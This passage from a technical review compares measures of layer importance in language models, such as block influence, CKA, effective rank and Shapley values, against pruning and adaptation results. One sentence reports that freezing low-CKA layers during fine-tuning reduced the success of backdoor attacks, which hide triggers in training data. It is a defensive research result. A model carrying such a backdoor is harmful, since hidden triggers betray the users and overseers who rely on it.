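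| Model | Number of layers | Books | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 20, 17, 21, 18, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 17 | 2, 3, 1, 20, 17 |
| s1.1-7B | 28 | 16, 17, 15, 14, 18 | 2, 16, 15, 5, 17 | 16, 2, 15, 17, 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 25, 27, 26, 24, 28 | 25, 24, 26, 23, 27 | 25, 23, 24, 26, 27 |

Someone removing three layers from Qwen3-8B would choose layers 17, 20 and 21 if they ranked the layers using the books, but layers 1, 2 and 3 if they used either set of mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking hardly changed with the choice of text.

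The difference shrinks when we remove more layers. In each reasoning model, six of the ten lowest-scoring layers are the same whether we score them on the books or the mathematics problems. The two sets of problems have nine of these layers in common in Qwen3-8B and all ten in s1.1-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, any two of the texts have at least nine in common.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the calibration text matters most for specialised models. That is plausible, but s1.1-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, so both sensitive models come from the Qwen family. With only three models tested, the sensitivity could come from the family rather than the specialised training. The texts also differ in more than subject. For example, the book sample had 10,000 passages and AIME24 has only 30 problems.

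LaCo, a method that merges similar neighbouring layers, was also sensitive to the text, but less so. When it had to merge three layers, using Wikipedia text or MATH500 led to two of the same three choices in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only one in s1.1-7B.

Usama and Jung's results are more reassuring. They used four kinds of text to select layers in Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B: web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics papers. Switching from web pages to any of the other texts changed at most two of the 13 to 16 layers the method kept, and raised perplexity after repair by at most 0.54.

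The results were stable partly because the method uses BI only to choose within groups of similar layers, so a change in the overall BI ranking has less effect. Keeping the number and length of the texts the same each time also helps explain the stability. Qwen2.5-7B gave stable results under these conditions, although its descendant s1.1-7B did not under the plain BI ranking.

The choice of text may also affect how well a pruned model works. *From LLMs to LRMs* compared several data sets by removing 20% of an instruction-tuned model and of a reasoning model. Both pruned models did best with their own original training data, while general text left them almost unable to do difficult tasks. But the main comparison changed both the text used to choose what to remove and the text used to repair the model, and it averaged the results of *ShortGPT* with those of a method that narrows layers instead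 of removing them. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from choosing better layers.

Effective rank and gradient norms depend on the text too, as the earlier tests with repeated tokens and with written reasoning showed.

### Averaging over tokens

Some researchers keep one row per token in the matrix of hidden states, so their scores describe how a layer arranges tokens. Others first average the hidden states of all the tokens in each text (mean pooling), so their scores describe how the layer arranges whole texts.

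For example, suppose hidden states vary equally along 100 directions. Along one of them, all tokens in a text share the same value, which depends on the topic. Along the other 99, the values vary independently from token to token. Averaging 128 tokens keeps all of the variance along the topic direction but divides the variance along the others by 128. The effective rank falls from 100 to 86, or to 15 if computed from squared singular values.

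If a layer keeps the topic value and replaces the other 99 values with unrelated ones, the CKA of its input and output, computed over many texts, is 0.01 for tokens and 0.99 for text averages. The layer has changed nearly everything that distinguishes the tokens within a text, but its pooled score is close to the 1 that a layer would get for changing nothing.

Pooling the states before computing BI can hide changes in the same way. Suppose a text has two tokens, both with the state (1, 0), and a layer changes the states to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each state turns by 45 degrees, so BI is 0.29. The average state is (1, 0) before and after the layer, so BI computed from the averages is 0. Usama and Jung compute BI from averages, so their values aren't directly comparable with those in *ShortGPT*.

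Pooling can also remove a distortion. If all texts have the same length and begin with the same special token, that token contributes the same vector to every average. Subtracting the mean removes this vector, so a massive activation on the start token has no effect on pooled CKA or on the centred effective rank of the averages. The activation does affect the pooled cosine, which Usama and Jung compute without subtracting the mean. This could be one reason CKA still gave usable groups in the four models whose cosine maps failed their test.

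Extreme tokens don't cancel in this way if their number varies from text to text, as it does for full stops.

Haggi-Mani and Rish keep one row per token for both CKA and effective rank, to avoid what they call a mean-pooling artefact. But token-level scores aren't always better for choosing which layers to keep. Usama and Jung compared the two approaches on three models by measuring perplexity after removing half the layers and repairing the model.

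| Model | Cosine similarity of text averages | CKA of individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.65 | 36.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 35.25 | 41.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.16 | 29.86 |

The text averages worked better in two of the three models. The comparison changes both the measure and the pooling, so it doesn't show which change made the difference.

Mistral's limited attention window is unlikely to have caused the result that Usama and Jung attribute to it. The original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, and their texts had only 128 tokens, so a window of that size would have excluded nothing. Massive activations fit the measurements better, since the largest value in Mistral was 412.8, compared with less than 50 in the other two models.

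### Controls for a layer ranking

The measures will sometimes disagree however carefully we compute them, as the four-token example shows. The following controls help separate these disagreements from those caused by outliers, small samples or the choice of text.

- **Outliers.** Report each score with and without the first token, and with and without outlier channels. Choose the channels by a fixed rule, such as the top 1% by average absolute value, and leave out the same ones at every depth. Otherwise, a difference between two layers could come from comparing different coordinates.
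- **Sample size.** For CKA and effective rank, use far more tokens than the hidden states have coordinates. Debiased CKA is an alternative when this isn't practical. Pooling makes the requirement harder to meet. Usama and Jung's sample has about 18 tokens for each coordinate of Qwen2.5-7B, but only one text for every seven coordinates.
- **Calibration text.** Repeat the ranking on several kinds of text, including the kind that the model will process in use. Keep the number and length of the texts the same, so that any change in the ranking comes from their content.
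- **Pooling and centring.** State whether each row is a token or the average of a text, and whether the calculation subtracts the mean. If the texts are short, also give their length, because the first token then makes up a larger share of the sample.

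## Do the measures predict what happens when a layer is removed or adapted?

Block influence predicts the damage from removing a layer weakly to moderately well. Fewer studies have tested the other three measures this way, and their results vary from model to model. Hinostroza and colleagues, who call block influence the "cosine-similarity score", proved that a model's lowest-scoring layer can be indispensable, then tested how well the score predicts lost accuracy in three real models.

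### How the lowest-scoring layer can be indispensable

The theorem covers any set of distinct labelled texts and any positive score, however small. For any such set and score, one can construct a transformer that labels every text correctly and has one middle layer with that score, while every other layer scores higher. Removing the lowest-scoring layer makes every answer wrong.

The simplest version of the proof uses three layers and hidden states with three coordinates. Every token's hidden state starts as (0, 1, 0). The model answers A if the first coordinate of the final hidden state is larger than the second, and B otherwise. The correct answer is always A.

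| Layer | What it does | State after the layer | Block influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.900 |
| 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| 3 | Adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.892 |

Without layer 2, the first coordinate is still zero when the state reaches layer 3, so multiplying it still gives zero. The final state is (0, 1, 0) and the model answers B. Replacing 10 with 100 lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005 without changing any answers.

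In the proof, layer 3 amplifies a small change made by layer 2, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Layers 1 and 3 also make large changes to a third coordinate that does not affect the output. These changes give both layers high scores. They also lower the score of layer 2, because the large third coordinate keeps that layer's input and output pointing in nearly the same direction.

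The example leaves out normalisation, and Hinostroza and colleagues argue that suitable scales and offsets can cancel it. This works with RMSNorm, which leaves a coordinate of zero at zero. With layer normalisation, the scales and offsets that work for the full model no longer cancel it exactly once layer 2 is removed. Layer 3 then receives 0.54 in the first coordinate instead of 0, and the answer is still correct, so the example no longer works. It would work again if layer 3 ignored values below 0.75 and amplified the rest more strongly.

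The theorem shows that a low score never guarantees that a layer is safe to remove, but it does not establish how often real models contain low-scoring layers that are unsafe to remove.

### Block influence and lost accuracy in three models

Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Six were multiple-choice tests. The other four contained web text, code, instructions and mathematics, and the model had to predict the last token of each example. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important, from the comparison and compared the remaining 28.

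The correlation between block influence and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. We would expect a negative correlation, because removing layers with higher scores should cause larger drops in accuracy. But block influence accounted for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance. *ShortGPT* reported a positive correlation between block influence and perplexity after removal, but it included the extreme layers at both ends.

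Each of the three correlations pools 280 layer-dataset pairs. Block influence hardly changes between datasets, while the typical drop in accuracy can change a lot. Pooling would therefore weaken the correlation even if block influence ranked the layers well within each dataset.

Layer 16 of OLMo has a low score, but removing it lowers accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

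Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by block influence and by the damage from removing them, for each model and dataset. A layer's two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. But a random ranking would get a layer's rank wrong 96.4% of the time, so almost any measure would look bad by this standard. Removing any one of many middle layers does nearly equal damage, so a small error in measured accuracy can change their order.

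They count 53.6% of the ranks as substantially wrong. The share expected by chance depends on the cut-off for a substantial error. In a random ranking, about 65% of the ranks would be more than five places off and about 54% would be more than seven places off. The correlations are therefore more informative than either percentage.

### Scoring layers by lost accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose removing a layer and measuring the damage directly. Their accuracy-based score is the fraction of the model's advantage over random guessing that it loses without the layer. If the full model barely beats guessing, a few changed answers can shift the score a lot.

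The effect of removing a layer on accuracy varies strongly between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowers accuracy by about 41% on mathematics but only about 1% on code. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raises accuracy on mathematics by about 25% and lowers it on code by about 6%. A layer's block influence, by contrast, is nearly the same on all ten datasets. Some of the variation in accuracy is probably noise, since each score depends on a limited number of right and wrong answers, but noise alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

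#### Pruning with different calibration data

To test whether the accuracy score selects better layers to remove, Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recomputing the scores after each removal. The table gives the pruned models' average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with no retraining. The unpruned model averages 69.99%. For the first column of results, they pruned a separate model for each test, using that test's training data.

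| Measure used to choose layers | Training data of each test | Mixture from all eight tests | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.49% | 65.04% | 50.23% |
| Block influence | 59.54% | 60.10% | 59.69% |
| Taylor score | 52.39% | 56.06% | 56.19% |
| Perplexity | 54.88% | 47.06% | 52.69% |

The accuracy score is clearly the best choice when the calibration data resemble the tests, and the worst when they are general web text. Block influence gives almost the same result in all three cases, so it is a reasonable default when you don't know how the pruned model will be used, even though it predicts the damage on any particular task poorly.

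The accuracy score takes hours to compute, compared with minutes for block influence. About 500 examples were enough for the accuracy score to identify roughly the same important layers as 3,000.

#### Re-running an earlier experiment

The choice of measure can also change what a pruning experiment seems to show about a task. Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive layers with a small angular distance between their input and output. Accuracy on MMLU held up at first, but accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell immediately, which suggested that reasoning depends on all the layers.

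Hinostroza and colleagues repeated this on LLaMA-3-8B and found the same pattern. When they chose which layers to remove by accuracy instead, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and its performance on GSM8K fell little after losing two. But their method also recomputes the scores after each step and can remove layers that are not consecutive. Using cosine similarity with this step-by-step procedure also made the fall on HellaSwag less abrupt, so the change of measure explains only part of the difference.

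#### Retraining after pruning

Retraining a pruned model, often called healing, can hide differences between the measures. Hinostroza and colleagues trained adapters on each test's training data after pruning. The accuracies below are their results averaged over the eight tests.

| Share of layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by block influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 62.7% |
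| 50% | 60.9% | 53.6% | 46.9% |

When a quarter of the layers are removed, the accuracy score and block influence are practically tied. Random removal is about ten points behind, although Hinostroza and colleagues also describe it as competitive. When half of the layers are removed, the accuracy score does clearly better. They chose the best training epoch using the test results, so all their figures are somewhat optimistic. Gromov and colleagues also found that retraining closed most of the gap between their similarity rule and a simpler rule that removes the deepest layers.

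### Other tests of single-layer removal

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested a different score on LLaMA-2-7B. A layer enlarges or shrinks relative errors in the hidden states by some factor, and the score measures how far that factor is from 1. Its Spearman correlation with the rise in perplexity after removing each layer was 0.46. Removing a layer raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers tested.

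Pruning eight layers by block influence removed them from layers 21 to 29, while pruning by the new score removed layers 7 to 14. With four layers removed, perplexity was 7.9 for the new score, 8.5 for block influence and 10.0 for removal from the end. Two measures can therefore select entirely different layers and still lead to pruned models of similar quality, since many layers do little damage when removed.

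*The Perplexity Trap*, a self-published blog post from January 2026, compares six measures on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It removes each of the 32 layers in turn and computes the Spearman correlation between each measure and the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Block influence" (relative norm change) | 0.571 | 0.396 |
| Angular distance | 0.585 | 0.348 |
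| Cosine similarity | −0.577 | −0.348 |
| CKA | −0.357 | −0.491 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.206 | 0.202 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, since high cosine similarity and high CKA should go with little damage. The six measures amount to about four, because angular distance and cosine similarity contain nearly the same information, as do the measures in the last two rows. The post defines block influence as the length of the update divided by the length of the input, so its correlation does not describe the usual cosine-based score. The post's CKA formula also does not subtract the mean. With these reservations, the results suggest that relative and angular measures predict perplexity damage moderately well, and better than unscaled distances do.

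Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied two small models that combine ordinary attention with mechanisms that keep a running summary of the text. The correlation between the same relative norm change and the average loss of accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge was 0.547 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.265 in Falcon-H1-0.5B.

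The first layer of the Qwen model may account for much of the higher correlation. Its relative norm change was 1.98, compared with averages of 0.50 to 0.59 for the other layers, and removing it caused the second-largest loss of accuracy. In Falcon, every layer runs attention and a state-space component side by side. Borobia and colleagues removed the two components separately but measured the norm change only for the whole layer, so the measure could not predict which mattered more.

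In the same study, one critical layer distorted a comparison with random removal. Removing the six ordinary attention layers from Qwen raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average. That average covers five random sets, one of which included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, so removing the attention layers was more harmful than a typical random removal, although the overall average suggests the opposite.

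### Choosing which layers to adapt

The evidence is encouraging for using CKA to choose which layers to adapt, but discouraging for using the effective rank of weights or the gradient norm.

#### CKA and layer substitution

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat and instruction models on five datasets each. They replaced groups of neighbouring layers in each fine-tuned model with the versions from before fine-tuning. If the test loss rises sharply, the changes that fine-tuning made to those layers were important.

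They also computed each layer's average CKA with its neighbours before fine-tuning, using the hidden state of the last token in each text. Replacing a layer with low average CKA tended to increase the loss more. Across the 25 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlations ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. They were much weaker for the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which had no chat training, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15.

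The strong correlations may rest on little independent evidence. Adjacent layers have most of their neighbours in common, so both CKA and the loss change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly if they share one broad feature. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, for example, the main shift in CKA lies between layers 8 and 14.

However, a practical test supports the result. When Liu, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the layers, the loss fell faster and further if those layers had low CKA. Freezing the low-CKA layers during fine-tuning also reduced the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. These attacks hide a trigger for bad behaviour in the training data. None of this shows what removing the layers would do, because the experiment replaces them with working earlier versions.

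#### Effective rank and gradient norm

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tried to choose sites for adapters that help a model cope with typing errors and similar noise. They placed adapters in groups of about five layers and trained them on GSM8K problems with added errors. They looked for measures of the original model that would have predicted which sites worked best. They computed effective rank and gradient norm for the query and value matrices in each layer's attention sublayer.

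| Measure | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length of the update | −0.52 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Effective rank of the weights | −0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gradient norm | 0.54 | −0.71 | −0.59 |

The correlations for effective rank and gradient norm range from 0.54 to 0.75 in absolute value, but their signs in Phi-3.5 are the opposite of those in the other two models. A high effective rank would therefore be a reason to adapt a layer in Llama-3 but a reason not to adapt one in Phi-3.5.

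Labiosa and colleagues then recorded predictions for two new models before testing them. In Qwen2.5-7B, effective rank and gradient norm pointed to layers 8 to 11. These layers were the worst site, lowering accuracy on the noisy problems by 7.8 percentage points, while layers 24 to 27 raised it by 0.3. In Gemma-2-9B, the measures pointed to layers 24 to 29, but no site changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

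The original correlations were unreliable for two reasons. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation is based on only three to five independent observations. The adapter results behind the correlations also came from a faulty test, which cut off the model's reasoning after 100 tokens and counted unfinished answers as empty. Adapters that merely shortened the answers could therefore appear to improve accuracy. With a high enough limit, one apparent gain of 7.3 points became a loss of 3.5. The predictions may therefore have failed as much because of the data used to select the measures as because of the measures themselves.

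No site in the corrected tests gave a large improvement. The largest gain was 1.1 points, from layers 27 to 31 of Llama-3-8B. Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses at earlier sites to the adapter changing the input to every later layer, even on text without errors. In the four models they measured, adapters at earlier sites disturbed the later hidden states more.

In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring the error-free hidden state at an early layer corrected many wrong answers, yet adapters placed at early layers did harm. The results differ because restoration supplies the right state for one text, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction and apply it to every text. The harm was much smaller on MMLU, where the model gives a short answer, so the results may apply mainly to tasks with long written reasoning.

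### Perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy and written answers

A measure that predicts one kind of damage may not predict another. In *The Perplexity Trap*, the rise in perplexity after removing a layer had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy on GSM8K (Spearman correlation of 0.073 in Mistral-7B and −0.083 in Llama-3.1-8B).

Layer 11 of the Llama model is the clearest example. Removing it raised perplexity by only 0.74, the smallest increase for any layer, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 48% to 22%. The test used only 100 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The 26-point fall is much larger than that error, but many of the smaller differences are not, and this noise pulls the overall correlation towards zero. The post also concludes that the six measures carry no information about reasoning, but it gives their correlations only with perplexity, which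 do not support that conclusion.

Models can also have similar accuracy but different perplexity. The table shows what happened when Borobia and colleagues removed all layers of one type from Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 47.6% |
| 6 with ordinary attention | 625 | 21.0% |
| 18 with linear attention | 268,337 | 20.2% |

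The two pruned models' perplexities differ by a factor of more than 400, but their accuracies differ by less than one point. Multiple-choice accuracy cannot fall much below chance, so it does not distinguish between badly damaged models.

Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, also argue that perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy on reasoning tasks. They attach a copy of the output matrix after every layer and measure how each layer changes the predicted probabilities on multiple-choice questions, for instance whether it makes the model more certain. They first remove the layers that change the predictions least.

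They use multiple-choice questions because, on ordinary text, a model's uncertainty about punctuation and function words can obscure its uncertainty about the task. This may be why Borobia and colleagues found that a similar measure, how much each component changed the predicted probabilities on Wikipedia text, did not correlate with lost accuracy in either hybrid model.

#### Damage to written reasoning

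Performance tends to fall most on tasks that require a written answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and a set of programming problems but left summary quality largely unchanged. The critical layers differed between models and tasks.

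Men and colleagues attributed the poor results of pruned models on GSM8K to errors that build up over a long answer. To check whether this was the whole explanation, Shrestha and colleagues asked for only the first token of the answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle of the Llama model, so pruning had damaged the model's arithmetic as well as its ability to write out a solution. Removing certain layers also produced more unbalanced parentheses in code.

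Retraining does not fully repair this damage. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, average accuracy on the simple arithmetic problems fell from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning on answers written by the unpruned model brought it back to 51.1%. A Llama model pruned by block influence recovered about 90% of its original multiple-choice performance, but only 63.4% on tasks with written answers. Even fine-tuning all of its weights on GSM8K problems raised its score on that test to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning.

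A layer ranking validated on multiple-choice tests may be unreliable for a model that has to write code or solve problems step by step. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly concludes that how models use their depth varies with the task, the metric and the model.

### What single removals miss

Even with the right task, removing each layer on its own does not show how layers work together. In Ye's small sorting models, several heads looked dispensable individually but not as a group. Hinostroza and colleagues found something similar in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on mathematics was 0.22 when they removed the eight layers with the lowest accuracy-based scores all at once, but 0.44 when they removed one layer at a time and recomputed the scores after each step.

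The scores of some remaining layers rose and others fell. Layer 17 went from moderately important in the full model to highly important after later layers were removed. Layer 31 became less important once layer 23 was gone, perhaps because it had been correcting errors that layer 23 introduced. Block influence cannot detect most of these changes, because removing a layer alters only the hidden states after it and leaves the block influence of earlier layers unchanged.

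Shrestha and colleagues call single-layer removals "diagnostic rather than predictive". They remove single layers to find possible kinds of damage, then check whether the same damage appears when they remove many layers.

Some of the measured damage may also occur because removing a layer gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. To correct for this, Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, replaced each removed layer in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B with its average update, a vector that is the same for every token. This improved accuracy on MMLU by up to 5 percentage points and worked as well as or better than small trained replacements. But it did not change how many layers the model could lose before its accuracy collapsed.

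### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for redundancy by considering a layer's contribution in many different combinations of layers. Imagine starting with no layers, adding them in a random order and recording how much each one improves the model when it arrives. A layer's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. If $S$ is the set of all $N$ layers and $v(s)$ is the performance of a model that has only the layers in $s$, then

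$$\phi_l=\sum_{s\subseteq S\setminus\{l\}}\frac{|s|!\,(N-|s|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(s\cup\{l\})-v(s)\bigr]$$

Suppose layers A and B supply the same information, worth 1 point of performance, and either layer alone is enough. Layer C independently adds 0.4 points.

| Layer | Loss from removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A and B each look useless when removed alone, but removing both would lower performance by one point. The Shapley values divide that point equally between them, and the three values add up to the model's total performance of 1.4.

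This makes Shapley values a fair way to share credit, but not necessarily the best way to choose layers for removal. Someone using them to remove one layer would pick C, which has the lowest value, and lose 0.4 points, although removing A or B would lose nothing. Removing layers one at a time avoids this mistake if one recomputes the losses after each removal, because the loss from removing B rises from 0 to 1 once A is gone.

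Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion subsets of layers, so in practice one has to estimate the values from a sample. Many of those subsets lack most of the layers, and a model built from one of them produces nonsense. A layer's effect in such a model may have little to do with its effect in a nearly complete one.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared Shapley values with cosine-based block influence as ways to choose which layers to prune. Using Shapley values computed from the language-modelling loss led to a lower average loss after pruning than using block influence, but much worse accuracy on MMLU. Pruning by Shapley values tended to remove layers from the first half of the network, whereas pruning by block influence tended to remove layers from the second half.

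Removing layers chosen by Shapley values computed from MMLU answers left MMLU accuracy much higher than removing layers chosen by block influence. That result is an upper bound, because Siddiqui and colleagues chose the layers using the test questions. They note that choosing layers for one task may lead to larger losses on others, so Shapley values depend on the choice of task, just as single removals do. The effect of removing layers chosen by block influence also varied by task. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly at first, but GSM8K accuracy fell significantly after one layer was removed.

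*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses a surrogate model to estimate how much each layer contributes, accounting for how layers depend on one another, without testing every combination. On LLaMA-2-7B, its method had the highest or nearly the highest average accuracy of the depth-pruning methods compared, and the others fell further behind as more layers were removed.

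## What the measures say about the late layers

In most pre-norm language models, the layers in the second half have low block influence, except for the last one or few. These low scores don't establish what role the layers play. Training may have failed to make use of them, or they may make small corrections that the model needs. The scores could also be low because each layer adds its update to a hidden state that already has a large norm.

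### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) observe that deep layers contribute much less than early ones, which they call the "curse of depth". They argue that these layers are poorly used because of pre-norm.

Their explanation starts with the residual stream, which grows with depth. Each sublayer divides its input by $\sigma_l$, the standard deviation of the hidden state's entries, so a small change in a hidden state with a large norm hardly affects the sublayer's output. The change passes through the layer almost unaltered, so the layer's Jacobian is close to the identity matrix.

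For a network with input $x_1$ and output $y_L$, they derive the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\|_2 \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the weights. Each factor approaches 1 as $\sigma_l$ grows, however slowly it grows. The speed of growth determines how much the late layers can do together. Suppose a 40-layer model has a variance of $\sigma_l^2=l$. The terms $1/\sigma_l$ add up to 7.6 over the first 20 layers and 3.7 over the last 20. If the variance instead starts at 1 and doubles at every layer, the sums are 3.4 and 0.003. Only with exponential growth do the last 20 layers amount to almost nothing.

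Sun and colleagues prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. The recursion in their proof multiplies the variance by about $1+1/\sigma_l$ at each layer, which gives roughly quadratic growth, so the exponential bound is loose. The proof also assumes that weights and hidden states are independent, but training makes them dependent. However, Kim and colleagues measured exponential growth in pre-norm models later in training, so the harmful exponential case can occur.

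The experimental evidence comes from removing one layer at a time. In DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B, removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, which is post-norm, the late layers mattered most. BERT also has a different training objective from the other three models, but the two small models in *Mix-LN* differed only in normalisation and showed the same contrast.

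Sun and colleagues also report that the angular distance between neighbouring layers falls below 0.2 in the later part of DeepSeek-7B and in nearly half of Qwen3-8B. A distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, so falling below this threshold isn't enough to show that a layer is close to the identity.

#### LayerNorm Scaling

The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of each sublayer in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model, and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model. In a 130-million-parameter model, it kept the variance of the last layer's output to about 25, compared with up to 175 under ordinary pre-norm, and removing late layers did more damage than it did under ordinary pre-norm.

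The scaling makes the inputs to late layers smaller, and so their updates too, so it isn't obvious why it should strengthen those layers. In the earlier example, where every layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the thirtieth layer has a BI of 0.016. If layer $l$ adds a vector of length $1/\sqrt{l}$ instead, the thirtieth layer's BI is only 0.003. So at the start of training, the scaling probably makes late layers turn the state even less, and any increase in their contribution has to develop as the model learns.

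### What the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B do

Csordás and colleagues examined both what late layers do and how much they change the state. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten math problems from GSM8K.

The length of each layer's update relative to the hidden state stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest in the attention sublayers.

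They then computed the cosine between each update and the state it is added to. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few and mostly negative in the rest of the first half. It turned positive near the middle, where the updates became shorter. They take a cosine of zero to mean that the layer writes something new, a negative one that it erases something, and a positive one that it strengthens what is already there. They caution that one update can do several of these at once, and that the cosine would not reflect its new content.

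Block influence barely changes with this reversal, because the sign of the cosine has little effect on it when updates are small. In this model, neighbouring hidden states have a high cosine similarity at every depth, often close to 1.

#### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the hidden states $h_l$.
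2. Run it again without layer $s$ and record the new states $\bar h_l$.
3. For every later layer $l$, compute how much its update has changed, relative to the update's original length:

$$C(s,l)=\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

If layer $l$ normally adds a vector of length 5, and skipping layer $s$ changes it by a vector of length 1, the relative change is 0.2. The reported value is the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts, because some layers may matter only occasionally. A second measurement is how much the skip changes the output probabilities.

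Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers' updates, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did.

A second version of the experiment isolates the effect on later tokens by skipping the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measuring only after that position. The effect can therefore reach later tokens only through attention. Except for the last few layers, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the updates for later tokens. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping an early layer did.

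The late layers therefore seem to work mostly independently of one another on the current prediction. This independence is partly due to their small updates, since leaving one out barely changes the next layer's input. Their large effect on the prediction does not follow from update size and is the more informative result.

Because this experiment takes the maximum, a layer scores highly if skipping it changes the prediction for a single token, even if it makes no difference to the others. This may be why many late layers matter here although removing one of them often leaves MMLU scores almost unchanged.

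#### Reading predictions off intermediate states

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every token, which we can compare with the model's actual prediction.

In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions began to approach the final prediction near the middle of the model, about where the updates became shorter. The divergence between the early and final distributions fell, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens rose sharply. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the distribution for the next token.

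The logit lens can underestimate how much information early layers hold. It decodes every intermediate state with the model's output matrix, but an early layer may store information in a form that this matrix can't decode. A tuned lens reduces this problem with a small adapter trained for each layer.

These experiments show how a layer with a very low BI can still change the answer. Suppose only two tokens are likely, and the first has a score 0.5 higher than the second, which gives it a probability of 62%. The hidden state has length 100, and a late layer adds a perpendicular update of length 2. This turns the state by about one degree, for a BI of 0.0002. If the update lies in the direction that separates the two tokens, it could lower the first token's score by 2 relative to the second's, and its probability would fall to 18%. (This ignores the final normalisation, which would rescale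 both numbers.)

The division into two halves does not hold for every model. Csordás and colleagues found it in Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and in a weaker form in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, but Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Its early layers mostly worked independently, and the model began to combine information from earlier tokens at around layer 40 of 64.

### Effective depth across sizes, training and tasks

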